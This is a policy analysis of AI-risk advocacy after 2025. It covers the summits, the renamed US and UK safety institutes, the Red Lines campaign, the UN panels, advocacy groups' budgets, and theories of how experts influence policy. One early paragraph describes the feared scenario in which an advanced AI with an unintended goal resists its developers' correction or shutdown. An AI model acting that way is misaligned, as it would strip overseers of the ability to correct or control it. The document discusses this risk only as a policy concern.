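# AI risk advocacy through scientific consensus and international forums after 2025

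## Why AI safety advocates looked beyond national governments

AI risk advocates are scientists and campaign groups who try to persuade governments and companies to guard against catastrophic AI risk, meaning the risk that advanced AI causes mass death or lasting loss of human control, through misuse or through the system's own behaviour. In 2023 and 2024, officials in Washington and London listened to them sympathetically. In 2025 the US government put AI investment, adoption and competition ahead of safety rules, and several other governments moved partly in the same direction. From that year the advocates also put more visible effort into international work: joint statements by scientists, the drafting of European rules, a call for a worldwide ban on certain uses of AI, and new bodies at the United Nations.

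### The advocates and what they fear

The best-known advocates are university scientists. Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for their work on neural networks, which underlie today's AI systems. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, co-wrote the standard AI textbook.

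Several non-profit groups work alongside them. The US-based Future of Life Institute organised the March 2023 open letter asking laboratories to pause training the largest models for six months. The Future Society works on AI policy, much of it in Brussels. The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) is based in Paris and has no formal tie to the similarly named Center for AI Safety in San Francisco.

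The advocates fear both misuse and loss of control. A capable model could give a small group the expert help it now lacks to make a biological weapon or attack a power grid. Control could be lost because developers train a model by rewarding behaviour that scores well, but cannot yet inspect the trained model to tell what goals it will pursue in a new situation. A very capable system with an unintended goal might try to prevent its developers from correcting it or switching it off, since either would interfere with that goal. But Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, has long dismissed the loss-of-control scenario, and other critics think it draws attention away from present harms such as biased decisions. The advocates also disagree among themselves about the remedy, with proposals ranging from compulsory testing to a halt in development.

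### From Bletchley to Paris

Official interest peaked in the autumn of 2023. On 30 October President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023). Section 4.2 told the Commerce Department to require companies developing sufficiently powerful models to report their training plans, their protections against model theft, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. Until officials set a finer definition, the requirement applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or more than 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Section 4.2 did not require companies to get permission before releasing a model.

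Two days later the British government opened the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Representatives of 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models, and named both intentional misuse and problems of control, which is close to the advocates' account of the danger. The declaration also opened with AI's "enormous global opportunities" and recommended "pro-innovation" regulation. It imposed no duties, and governments only encouraged developers to be open about how they measure and limit dangerous capabilities.

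At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which the UK government published, and more had joined by February 2025. They promised to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable and to explain how they would stay below them. Separately, 27 nations agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe risks, such as help with building biological or chemical weapons, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. All these commitments were voluntary, and there was already reason to doubt that voluntary promises would hold. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cited a late April 2024 Politico report that three of the four developers that had agreed at Bletchley to testing before release had yet to give the British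 institute access to their systems.

The turn away from national governments began in Washington on 20 January 2025, when President Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day back in office. The revocation is one line in a list of 78 orders and memoranda in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). The reasons Trump gave there concern diversity programmes, the border and climate policy, not AI. He set out his AI policy on 23 January in a second order, published in the Federal Register as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Its stated aim was to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", and it required officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and suspend, revise or rescind whatever stood in the way of that aim.

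Less than three weeks later, on 10 and 11 February, France hosted the third summit with India as co-host. Its name, the AI Action Summit, no longer included the word "safety". The closing statement, which the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) posted with a list of signatories, covers access to AI in poorer countries, energy use, jobs and open models. In a short paragraph on safety, the signatories praise the Bletchley and Seoul summits and promise to keep addressing risks to "information integrity", meaning roughly the spread of false or manipulated content. The statement does not mention catastrophic harm or loss of control.

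The Canadian list of signatories to the Paris AI summit declaration includes 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission, while the Center for Strategic and International Studies counted 61 signatories in *France's AI Action Summit*. China signed, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not, for different reasons. Vice-President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety (Washington Examiner, *JD Vance praises AI as 'most promising' technology seen 'in generations'*). He also warned that "excessive regulation" could kill the industry (Hallam, 2025, *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*). Britain's complaint was nearly the opposite. A spokesman for the prime minister said that the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and avoided "harder questions" about national security.

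The Paris statement hardly touched on catastrophic risk, so whether a government signed it is weak evidence of how much that government cared about the risk. The hosts had shifted their focus toward opportunity. President Macron used the summit to promote investment in French AI and, Hallam reported, said he too favoured cutting red tape, though he held that some regulation was necessary for public trust. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, also promised less bureaucracy.

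Britain and the United States then renamed the government bodies they had created to test advanced AI models. Britain had set up its AI Safety Institute around the time of Bletchley. On 14 February 2025 the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced that it would become the AI Security Institute. In a letter to the chair of Parliament's science and technology committee, Kyle (2025) said the institute would leave aside bias and freedom of speech and concentrate on the gravest risks, including chemical and biological weapons and cyber-attacks. He added that risks might come "from the models themselves", citing a scientific report led by Bengio. On paper, the British institute kept the advocates' main concerns and dropped others.

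On 3 June 2025, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced that the US institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Lutnick complained, in remarks reported by CIO Dive, of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security", and said innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". But he also wanted the centre to look for vulnerabilities and threats in American and foreign systems. It stayed inside the government's standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and according to NIST (2025) it would be industry's main point of contact for testing. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, even welcomed the announcement as a continuation of the institute's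 core mission.

A government that puts AI investment, adoption and competition ahead of safety rules can be called "opportunity-first". The United States clearly fit that description in 2025, while Britain fit it only in part, given what Kyle kept. The American position shifted in June 2026, when Trump asked companies to submit their most powerful models for government testing before release, though this was again voluntary (WUSF, *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models*, 2026).

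### Four routes abroad

An advocate might understandably look abroad after this, since one president had undone another's reporting rules with a signature. A government that fears falling behind a rival is also reluctant to bind its own companies alone, and an international rule would, in principle, bind the rival too. The governments at Bletchley had made a related point when they called many AI risks "inherently international in nature". But the United States also takes part in most international forums, and moving the discussion abroad does not make it more willing to accept limits.

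The advocates used four main routes.

In a consensus document, scientists from several countries state their shared views on AI risks or research needs. The main examples are the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned after the Bletchley summit and Bengio chairs, and the Singapore Consensus, a set of research priorities first issued in May 2025.

The EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the EU Code) is a voluntary way for developers to show that they meet duties under the AI Act, the European Union's main AI law. Safety researchers helped draft the Code. The Act covers models on the European market wherever their developers are based, so it applies to the large American developers.

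On 22 September 2025, advocates launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which appeals to governments to reach an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026. A red line is a use or behaviour of AI that would be prohibited under all circumstances, such as letting an AI system decide whether to launch nuclear weapons.

The UN General Assembly appointed the 40 experts of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in February 2026, and member states held the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva that July. Governments had promised both in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, before the shift in American policy, and the Paris signatories repeated the promise.

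### How the United Nations decides

Two of these routes lead to the UN, where the word "adopted" can mean very different things.

The UN General Assembly has 193 member states with one vote each. Its resolutions are only recommendations to states under the UN Charter, but its decisions on the UN's internal matters do take effect. These include approving budgets, creating bodies and appointing people to them. The Assembly can therefore set up a scientific panel on AI but cannot order any country to follow the panel's advice.

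Most draft resolutions go first to one of six main committees, each made up of all the member states. The First Committee deals with disarmament, for example, and the Second with economic questions. The committee votes, and some weeks later the full Assembly votes again, usually with a similar result. One resolution can have two vote counts, so a news report may give the committee's count rather than the final one. Some drafts skip the committees and go straight to the full Assembly.

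States adopt many resolutions without a vote, which suggests that nobody objected strongly enough to force one, though some may have been quite reluctant. If a member asks for a recorded vote, the UN lists every state as in favour, against or abstaining. This list is some of the best evidence of where governments stand, but only on that text and on that day. A government may vote for a resolution because doing so has no consequences for it, or against it because of one paragraph. Delegates often explain their votes aloud, and the explanations can matter more than the totals. Most questions need a simple majority of those voting yes or no, while important questions, as the Charter defines them, need two-thirds.

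The Security Council is the UN body that can bind all member states on matters of peace and security. A substantive decision needs votes from nine of its 15 members and no veto from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States. A binding Council rule on AI could therefore pass only if neither the United States nor China, whose companies build most of the leading models, vetoed it.

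A treaty binds only the states that join it, normally by signing and then ratifying it under their own law, and it usually takes effect only once a set number have done so. The UN General Assembly can start treaty negotiations by majority vote, so a large majority can produce a treaty that none of the states with major AI developers has joined. The summit statements from Bletchley and Paris have even less legal standing, since they are political declarations made outside the UN system.

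### Visibility and leverage

Visibility is attention to a concern, such as press coverage, speeches, signatures or invitations, that does not change a decision. Kyle's letter of February 2025 is an example. In it, a cabinet minister cited the report led by Bengio to Parliament on the danger that worries Bengio most. This was prominent attention, but nothing in the letter suggests that Kyle would have drawn the institute's remit differently without the report.

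Advocates have leverage when their work causes or strengthens a change in a rule, a budget or a developer's conduct. For example, officials might draft a rule that makes it optional for developers to test their models for loss of control. If researchers object in writing, and the officials make the test compulsory in the next draft and record the objection as their reason, the researchers have had leverage over that rule, even if no newspaper covered it.

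For each of the four routes, the question is whether advocates changed what governments and developers did or only made their concern better known. Answering it requires a comparison with what would have happened anyway, which is hard to make because governments also respond to accidents, rivals, voters and companies that want the same rules everywhere. A minister may quote a famous scientist to defend a policy already decided, and an advocate who improves a text in private may leave little trace.

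## Whether effort moved abroad or only widened

Advocates became more visible at the UN and at summits after January 2025, but that alone does not show that they shifted effort there. If they did, they should have cut their work aimed at national governments, or at least given it a smaller share of their money and staff. National and international work should have grown together if advocates only widened their effort.

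"Abroad" is also ambiguous. A group can work in many countries by lobbying their national parliaments without ever working through the UN. A summit in Paris is abroad for an American group but not for CeSIA, which is French.

### New work in international forums

CeSIA, founded around the spring of 2024, comes closest to having moved its effort abroad. An early fundraising request described round tables and panels to improve the French debate about AI, for which it had already raised $150,000. By December 2025 it wanted money for diplomacy. *From Nobel Signatures to Binding Red Lines* laid out CeSIA's calendar for 2026: meetings with diplomatic missions in New York and Geneva in January, events around the AI summit in Delhi in February, a G7 statement in June, the UN's Global Dialogue in July and a General Assembly resolution in September. CeSIA also planned to bring AI companies together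 to agree on common risk thresholds.

CeSIA asked for fairly small sums, at least $150,000 for the first half of 2026 and about $400,000 for the full year. Nine days before the request closed, donors had pledged nothing. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, had recommended CeSIA for $2 million over two years, but none of that money had arrived. CeSIA also told donors that other groups active at the UN had declined to work on red lines. As a fundraiser, CeSIA had a reason to present itself as the only candidate, and those groups may have been busy with other UN business. Still, their reported refusal is some evidence against the idea that the whole movement went to the UN with the same project.

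CeSIA runs the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* with The Future Society. On the call's website, the organisers reported contacts with diplomats from over twenty countries and six workshops within six months. Two workshops were in Paris, and New York, London, Singapore and Delhi had one each. At least three took place alongside larger gatherings: an AI research conference in Singapore, the government summit in Delhi, and the Paris conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), a non-profit that promotes research and policy on safe AI. This was new work, but the totals give little idea of how much, because a contact with a diplomat could be a handshake at a reception or several months of talks.

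AI Safety Connect is a new series of meetings for officials, companies and researchers. Nicolas Miailhe and Cyrus Hodes, who had co-founded The Future Society, held the first one in Paris in February 2025, around the AI Action Summit. The second took place in New York that September, during the UN General Assembly. According to *AI Safety Connect Addresses a Key Concern at the U.N. General Assembly*, in Communications of the ACM, Finland's foreign minister and Singapore's digital minister spoke there. Bengio and Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, gave the keynotes, and Aguirre then discussed red lines with the two lead organisers of the Global Call.

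The third meeting took place in New Delhi in February 2026. Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026) lists the head of the OECD and ministers from Singapore and Malaysia among the speakers. The organisers now plan two meetings a year, at the AI summits and at the UN General Assembly. Governments pay for some of this. The Millennium Project, a futures-research group that took part in one of the meetings, named Singapore, Canada and India among the sponsors.

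It is harder to show that the change in Washington caused any of this. The first AI Safety Connect meeting opened about two weeks after Trump's second AI order, and an international event usually takes longer than that to organise. Its founders may have seen the change coming after the November 2024 election, but they could just as well have chosen the date to fit a summit that was already scheduled. When CeSIA explained its timing to donors, it cited forecasts of dangerous AI capabilities and the diplomatic opportunities of 2026, above all France's presidency of the G7, but not American policy.

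### International work before 2025

Much of the international work is older than the Trump administration's policy. Semafor's *World leaders demand consensus on AI safety in open letter* (2025) describes the Global Call as the latest in a series of appeals going back years. The International AI Safety Report goes back to the Bletchley summit. At the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, participants issued a statement in Beijing in 2024 that already called for red lines, including one on AI systems that copy or improve themselves without human oversight. At one meeting, the scientists spent the first half writing a statement and then presented it to policy experts, including former heads of state, according to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, a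 US group concerned mainly with human rights, lists appeals it has made to the UN since 2022.

The Future of Life Institute offers the best comparison, because it has published figures from before and after January 2025. It spent $17.4 million in 2024, including $5.3 million on policy research, outreach and advocacy, according to its *2024 Annual Report* (2026). It listed 22 staff, not counting its board. One led its work on AI safety summits, one did research on the EU and one headed its work on military AI.

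The institute was already active in several places. Its staff took part in conferences on autonomous weapons in Sierra Leone and Austria, and it wrote a guide to the subject for diplomats. In the United States it concentrated on SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed. Its grants that year included $1.85 million to IASEAI and $294,160 to The Elders, a group of former world leaders. Two of The Elders, Mary Robinson of Ireland and Juan Manuel Santos of Colombia, signed the Global Call in 2025.

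### Growth at home

In February 2026 the same institute began its "Protect What's Human" campaign in the United States. Hardin (2026), in *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign*, reported that it would start in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina and could cost up to $8 million. That maximum is more than the institute spent on all its policy work in 2024, and twenty times what CeSIA wanted for a year of diplomacy and company workshops.

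Hardin tied the launch to the 2026 elections and to the money industry was putting into them. Much of that money goes through super PACs, American political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. One of them, Leading the Future, which technology executives and investors set up in August 2025, has raised over $125 million to support candidates who oppose state AI rules, according to Futurism's *Influencer Era*, which draws on the Financial Times. It still had $31.5 million at the end of June 2026, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). An unfriendly federal government therefore gave advocates a reason to spend more at home as well as to look abroad.

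The Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026 belongs to the same domestic effort. According to Hardin's *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (2026), a coalition drafted it over several workshops and met in New Orleans to ratify it. Its 33 principles fall under five headings, including human control, limits on the concentration of power, and the responsibility of AI companies. The signatories oppose legal personhood for AI systems. They want bots to be labeled as bots and executives to be criminally liable in some cases of serious harm. Hardin also cited a poll in which 83% agreed that "Humanity must remain in control of AI", a statement few people would dispute.

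*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) draws its supporters mostly from American politics. The left-wing campaigner Ralph Nader and Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon both endorsed it. Its website lists about forty organisations, including the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders, the Future of Life Institute and the campaign groups ControlAI and PauseAI. Bengio, Russell and PauseAI backed both this declaration and the Global Call. They had not given up on American politics, but signing takes little time, so the overlap is weak evidence of where they put their effort.

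ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans), made national lawmakers its main audience. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* describes how its staff in Britain brief members of parliament one at a time and ask each to support binding regulation in public. ControlAI (2026) reported that by March 2026 it had briefed 279 lawmakers and more than 90 US congressional offices, and that over 110 British lawmakers had joined its coalition. It had one employee each in Canada and Germany, where the number of lawmakers briefed rose from about 50 to more than 100 in two months. It planned to expand significantly in the United States next.

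ControlAI's work expanded into more countries, but through their national parliaments. Its demands can still be international. In Canada, more than 30 members of parliament and senators backed a statement asking their government to negotiate a verified international ban on superintelligence, according to AI Governance Tracker's *Cross-party MPs and senators back ControlAI campaign to prohibit superintelligent AI*. Such a campaign is hard to classify when dividing advocates' budgets into national and international work.

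GovAI, a British research group, expanded its work in Washington. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes more research for US policymakers and, for the first time, groups of research fellows in both Washington and London. GovAI planned a larger presence in Washington for 2026. Some of the new research dealt with questions that an opportunity-first government asks, such as how to measure AI's effects on jobs, how to promote American AI exports and whether data centres are cheaper to build in the United Arab Emirates. GovAI seems to have responded to the new administration partly by broadening its subjects, while continuing to study biological risks and companies' safety practices.

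### What the money and staff figures leave out

Published spending figures give too little detail about venue to show whether effort moved abroad or only widened. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Financial Statements*, its total spending rose to $46.2 million in 2025, including $26.7 million in grants to other charities. Its other spending was about $19.5 million, up from about $9 million the year before.

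The institute's accountants sorted these costs by type, such as $5.8 million for marketing and communications and $1.7 million for travel and events. They did not sort them by country, so flights to Geneva and Washington are counted together. Nor did they name the charities that received the grants. The accounts also exclude spending by separate sister organisations for Europe and Asia, on whose boards Aguirre sits. One donor supplied 99% of the institute's income in 2025, so the institute's growth is poor evidence of how donors in general see the choice between national and international work.

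Staff totals also do not show how many people work on international forums. The Future of Life Institute reported more than 35 full-time staff in early 2026. GovAI's research team grew from 11 to 17 during 2025. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a legal research group with separate programmes on American and EU law, went from 20 core staff to 28, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). In Brussels, the Centre for Future Generations' *Annual Report 2025* gives a figure equivalent to 35 full-time staff. Groups growing as fast as GovAI and LawAI can add international work without taking anyone off national work, so new activity at the UN does not imply less national work.

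Advocates also write annual reports and funding requests partly to attract donors, so they have more reason to announce a new UN programme than to mention that they stopped visiting a ministry. Grants are also hard to assign to one venue. The Future of Life Institute labelled its 2024 grants to IASEAI and to Encode, an American youth group, as general support, which the recipients could spend on almost any of their work.

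The largest omission from the accounts may be the scientists' own time. When Bengio or Russell speaks at a UN meeting, he does so during his working week as a university professor, and those hours need not appear in any advocacy group's budget. International advocacy depends heavily on a few such people, and their attention could have shifted a good deal without the change appearing in the accounts.

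### A judgement

Effort seems to have widened rather than moved abroad. The Future of Life Institute and ControlAI expanded their national campaigns in the same months that the Global Call and AI Safety Connect were growing, and none of the groups described here reported closing national work to pay for international work. Their published material does not show whether international work grew as a share of the total.

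Even CeSIA kept a strong base in France. In *How to prevent AI's 2008 moment*, it told job applicants in May 2026 that it aimed to replace companies' voluntary commitments with binding ones over the next 18 months, through disclosure laws and independent testing as well as international coordination. It had commissioned a poll of French opinion on AI, and two of its three vacancies required fluent French. Some of its lobbying at home was also lobbying abroad, because it used the French government to gain influence in international politics. According to their joint questionnaire, CeSIA and the Paris Peace Forum, which organises an annual conference on global problems, were consulting funders of AI safety research in support of France's G7 programme.

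## How international venues are supposed to produce influence, and how to test it

CeSIA's plan to work through the French government assumes that advocates who cannot influence one government directly can influence it through others. Political scientists were studying when this works long before today's AI systems existed, mostly in campaigns on the environment, weapons and human rights. On AI, the United States is hard to influence this way because many of the leading developers are American, the government put opportunity first in 2025, and few outsiders can put much pressure on it.

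### Experts and uncertain governments

Governments sometimes have to agree on policy for problems their officials barely understand. Peter Haas (1992) argued in *Introduction*, the first article in a journal issue on experts and international policy, that these officials may turn to an epistemic community. He meant a network of professionals with recognised expertise who share values, beliefs about what causes the problem, standards for judging evidence, and a policy project.

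On his account, influence begins when officials cannot tell what a policy would do. It often takes a crisis before they realise this and ask experts for help. The experts explain causes and likely effects, which can change what officials think their country's interests are. They also propose policies and rule out others as unworkable. Some experts then take posts in ministries, regulators or international secretariats, where their influence can outlast the crisis. Their ideas reach other countries when officials persuade their foreign counterparts, or when experts in several countries give the same advice.

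Haas expected experts to have more influence where officials have no settled views. When the evidence is ambiguous and the experts split into factions, he wrote, politics tends to decide the matter. This is a problem for AI risk advocacy because Bengio and LeCun disagree about whether loss of control is a serious danger. Haas also distinguished epistemic communities from interest groups and social movements, whose members want the same thing without sharing an explanation of the problem. The coalition behind the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which included both Ralph Nader and Steve Bannon, looks like a social movement. Researchers who study whether models can help someone build a biological weapon might qualify as an epistemic community on that subject.

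Experts don't have to agree on everything to influence policy. Adler (1992) studied the American arms control experts whose ideas the US government took into negotiations with the Soviet Union, and found several factions that shared some views and had common rivals. But these experts were working inside a great power rather than pressing it from abroad.

Haas granted that the international distribution of power strongly limits how far states follow expert networks. A powerful government that thinks it already knows its interests has little reason to ask for advice. A report written in Singapore or Geneva is therefore unlikely to change American policy by itself. American officials would also have to be unsure what to do, most likely after a shock, and their close advisers would have to accept the report's findings.

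Even an invitation to advise is weak evidence of influence. Haas noted that leaders may consult experts to justify a policy they have already chosen, or to have someone to blame if it fails. Cross (2013) observed in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* that most research on Haas's theory covers only groups of scientists and one case at a time, which makes it hard to tell what governments would have done without the experts.

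### The boomerang pattern

Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink described a more confrontational route in *Activists Beyond Borders* (1998). Activists whose own government blocks them ask international campaign groups for help. Those groups persuade foreign governments or international institutions to press the blocking government. The route is called the "boomerang" because the demand leaves the country and returns with outside pressure behind it. E-International Relations' *From Transnational to Transcalar* calls this a local-international-local pattern.

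The last step works only if the outsiders can give or withhold something the blocking government wants, such as money, trade or a good reputation. *The Boomerang Pattern* (Bassano, 2014) points out that the model mainly describes Third World groups fighting human rights violations in their own countries. Their governments are often easier to pressure. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) notes that the UN and the World Bank may have leverage over weak or developing states, but campaign networks can rarely coerce powerful states and have to persuade them.

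The boomerang effect should therefore have little influence, if any, on Washington. The main exception is when the pressure comes from a foreign government that controls a market American companies need. The European Union controls such a market, but its rules apply to companies and could change their conduct without changing American policy. Finnemore and Sikkink mention a similar shortcut in environmental campaigns, where activists lobbied polluting corporations directly, including McDonald's over its sandwich packaging.

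American advocates also have more access to their own government than the advocates described in the model. They can still lobby Congress, as ControlAI does, and state legislatures. International work might help them there because, as Finnemore and Sikkink observed, campaigners with a minority position at home often cite international norms to strengthen it. A senator who already wants compulsory testing could point to an agreement signed by dozens of other countries. This effect is more modest than that of foreign pressure, and it requires a senator who wants the rule.

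The pattern can also run in reverse. *Inverting the Boomerang* (2017) describes international groups that are blocked in international policy and respond by starting a campaign with local activists. ControlAI's campaign among Canadian lawmakers for an international ban on superintelligence somewhat resembles this.

### How norms spread

A norm is a standard of appropriate behaviour for a particular kind of actor, such as a state. An AI red line is a proposed norm, and its supporters hope governments will come to consider crossing it unacceptable. Finnemore and Sikkink divided the life of a norm into three stages.

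In the first stage, committed people called norm entrepreneurs persuade some states to adopt a norm. They usually need an organisation to work from, either one they build or an existing body such as the UN. If enough states adopt the norm, it reaches a tipping point and the second stage begins, a "cascade" in which other states follow quickly. These states may want to look legitimate, to fit in or to be well thought of, and they may adopt the norm without any campaign at home. In the third stage, people take the norm for granted and stop debating it. Many proposed norms never reach the tipping point.

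Finnemore and Sikkink suggested that tipping rarely happens before about a third of all states have adopted the norm, which would be 65 of the UN's 193 members. They relied mainly on women's suffrage and the landmine ban. About twenty states had adopted women's suffrage by 1930, and some 48 more did so over the next twenty years. The landmine ban went from 60 supporters in May 1997 to 124 in December. Finnemore and Sikkink called the idea of a threshold tentative, and two cases are weak evidence for one.

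Which states join also matters. A state is "critical" if the norm cannot achieve its purpose without it. France and Britain produced landmines, so their support for the ban mattered more than that of a country that neither made nor used them. The landmine norm spread even though the United States refused to sign, but the United States and China are both critical to a ban on self-improving AI, because advanced AI development is concentrated in far fewer countries than landmine production was. A hundred states without a leading developer could adopt such a ban without affecting any major laboratory.

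A norm is more likely to succeed if it is clear and specific, and if it protects innocent people from bodily harm that follows from its cause in a few steps. A ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons fits this description well, but a ban on AI that improves itself without oversight fits it badly, because the harm would come at the end of a long chain of events and experts dispute whether it would come at all. Finnemore and Sikkink also expected states that feel insecure about their standing to embrace new norms most eagerly. A great power confident of its standing would presumably be less eager.

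"International Norm Dynamics and Political Change" measures the strength of a norm separately from behaviour. When the United States explained why it needed to keep landmines in South Korea, it showed that it recognised the norm against them, even though it didn't follow it. Similarly, if American officials began to argue that some AI system was a justified exception to a red line, that would be evidence that the norm existed, but not that it had restrained anyone.

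### What makes an assessment usable

*Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2003) concluded that scientific information is more likely to lead to action when it is salient, credible and legitimate, all three together. Information is salient if it bears on a decision the user has to make, credible if the user believes the science is sound, and legitimate if the user thinks the people who produced it followed a fair process and took account of different interests.

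Scientists and officials tend to disagree about what counts as good evidence or a fair procedure, so someone has to work at the boundary between them, translating technical terms, finding out what officials need to decide, and settling disputes about who takes part. Cash and his colleagues drew on more than 30 case studies, according to *Volcano alert level systems*, which applies the idea to eruption warnings.

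Audiences judge these qualities differently, and improving one can damage another. Cash, Clark and Alcock examined such trade-offs in cases that included El Niño forecasts and North Atlantic fisheries. Letting governments nominate an AI report's authors might make the report more legitimate to those governments but less credible to scientists, who would suspect political appointments.

An assessment cannot pressure a great power and can only be useful to it. Most governments may see a UN panel with members from every region as legitimate, but one that distrusts the UN may not. A government that puts AI's opportunities first may also find a report on human extinction irrelevant to this year's decisions, yet take an interest in cyber-attacks or the theft of American models. Kyle kept weapons and cyber-attacks in the British institute's work and dropped bias, which suggests which subjects governments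 will consider. Scientists may therefore have to narrow their message to be heard, which may mean leaving out the risk they worry about most.

The three qualities are also easy to find in hindsight, because any report a government used must have seemed relevant to somebody. To test the idea properly, researchers would need to ask officials what they think of a report before anyone knows whether the officials will act on it.

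### Five levels of influence

These theories concern different kinds of success, from getting a minister's ear to changing what a state does. The scale below separates them.

| Level | What has happened | Observation that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Officials or journalists notice the concern | A minister mentions it in a speech or cites the scientists' report |
| Agenda | A body with the power to decide takes it up | A formal agenda item, a draft resolution or a team of officials with the job of preparing one |
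| Text | Official wording reflects the concern | A clause in the final document that was missing or weaker in an earlier draft |
| Obligation | Someone now has to act | A law, binding decision or approved budget that says who must do what |
| Conduct | A developer or government behaves differently | Test records, a delayed release or restricted access, preferably with outside confirmation |

The levels don't have to occur in order. A company might read a paper about a dangerous capability and restrict its model the same week, without any law requiring it. An obligation might change nothing because companies were already doing what it requires. The Seoul commitments of 2024 reached the level of text, but they affected conduct only if companies did something they would not have done otherwise. The EU Code is harder to place because signing it is voluntary but the legal duties behind it are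 mandatory.

Reaching a level does not show who was responsible. Officials who add a clause about loss of control may have had the idea themselves, so advocates who claim influence have to show that the change would not have happened without their work.

### Process tracing

Process tracing is one way to test such a claim. The researcher works out which steps must have taken place if the claim is true, then checks whether each left the evidence it should have. Haas recommended a similar procedure for studying experts. The researcher establishes who belonged to the group and what they believed, follows what they did, and looks for points at which they influenced officials. The researcher also considers which other outcomes were realistic and what else could explain the decision. Haas wanted researchers to compare countries where the experts were active with countries where they were not, and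 to compare policy before and after the experts became involved.

Suppose advocates say a scientists' statement led officials to add a testing duty to a rule. For this to be true, officials must have known about the statement, or at least its contents, before they settled the wording. Political scientists call this a hoop test, meaning that a claim that fails it is rejected. If officials finished the text in March and first heard of the statement or its contents in May, the claim is false. If they read the statement in January, the claim survives but is not much stronger, since officials read many things that do not influence them.

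A smoking-gun test looks for evidence that would nearly prove the claim, such as an internal memo in which a drafter wrote that she had added the duty because of the statement. Failing to find such a memo weakens the claim only slightly, because officials seldom record who persuaded them and often keep their files closed.

Most evidence is weaker than this and only makes a claim somewhat more or less likely. One can put rough numbers on it by stating the claim as odds and multiplying:

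new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability of the evidence if it is false)

A failed hoop test multiplies the odds by almost zero, and a smoking gun multiplies them by a very large number.

This example uses an imaginary statement and made-up numbers. Before seeing any evidence, a researcher puts the odds that the statement shaped a rule at 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. A drafter of the rule then testifies that it did. The researcher thinks there was a 40% chance of hearing this if the statement had shaped the rule, and a 5% chance if it had not, since people misremember and are sometimes polite. The testimony is therefore eight times as likely if the statement shaped the rule. Multiplying the original odds by 8 gives 8 to 4, or 2 to 1, a probability of about 67%.

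The researcher then finds the same wording in an earlier law. Officials often copy old laws, so this discovery is four times as likely if the statement had no effect (say, 80% against 20%). Dividing the previous odds of 2 to 1 by 4 gives odds of 1 to 2, or a probability of 33%. The claim is still more likely than at the start, but probably false.

The result depends heavily on how the researcher judges each piece of evidence. If the drafter is an old colleague of the scientists, her testimony might be only twice as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, which would lower the final probability to about 11%. The pieces of evidence must also be independent, so two drafters who have discussed the matter should not count as two witnesses. The same scientists may also have influenced the wording of the earlier law, in which case the researcher has to trace that law's origins as well.

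### Common mistakes

A signature on a statement is evidence of attention, but it is evidence of influence only if the signatory then does something it would not have done otherwise. Most people who sign a statement already agreed with it, and governments can easily sign a text that requires nothing of them. Campaigners still tend to report signatures as results because they are easy to count.

Separating the influence of advocates from the effects of events is harder, because on Haas's theory a crisis both makes officials consult experts and gives them a reason to act. If a government requires security tests after a serious AI-assisted cyber-attack, the attack may explain the whole decision, even if advocates had asked for such tests for years. Researchers can check whether governments that suffered similar attacks, but had no active advocates, made the same rule. They can also look for details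 that the attack does not explain. A duty to test for loss of control, for example, would be a strange response to an ordinary cyber-attack, and would suggest that advocates influenced the rule. Advocates can deserve credit for a rule's content even if they had no effect on its timing. Haas complicated the distinction between advocates and events by adding that a scientific report can itself be the shock that makes officials act.

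The academic literature may encourage too much optimism about international advocacy. A review of this research by Hall and colleagues begins with work on the power of activist networks in disarmament, climate policy and human rights. Campaigns that achieved nothing are less attractive subjects for books, so the published cases probably overstate how often campaigns succeed.

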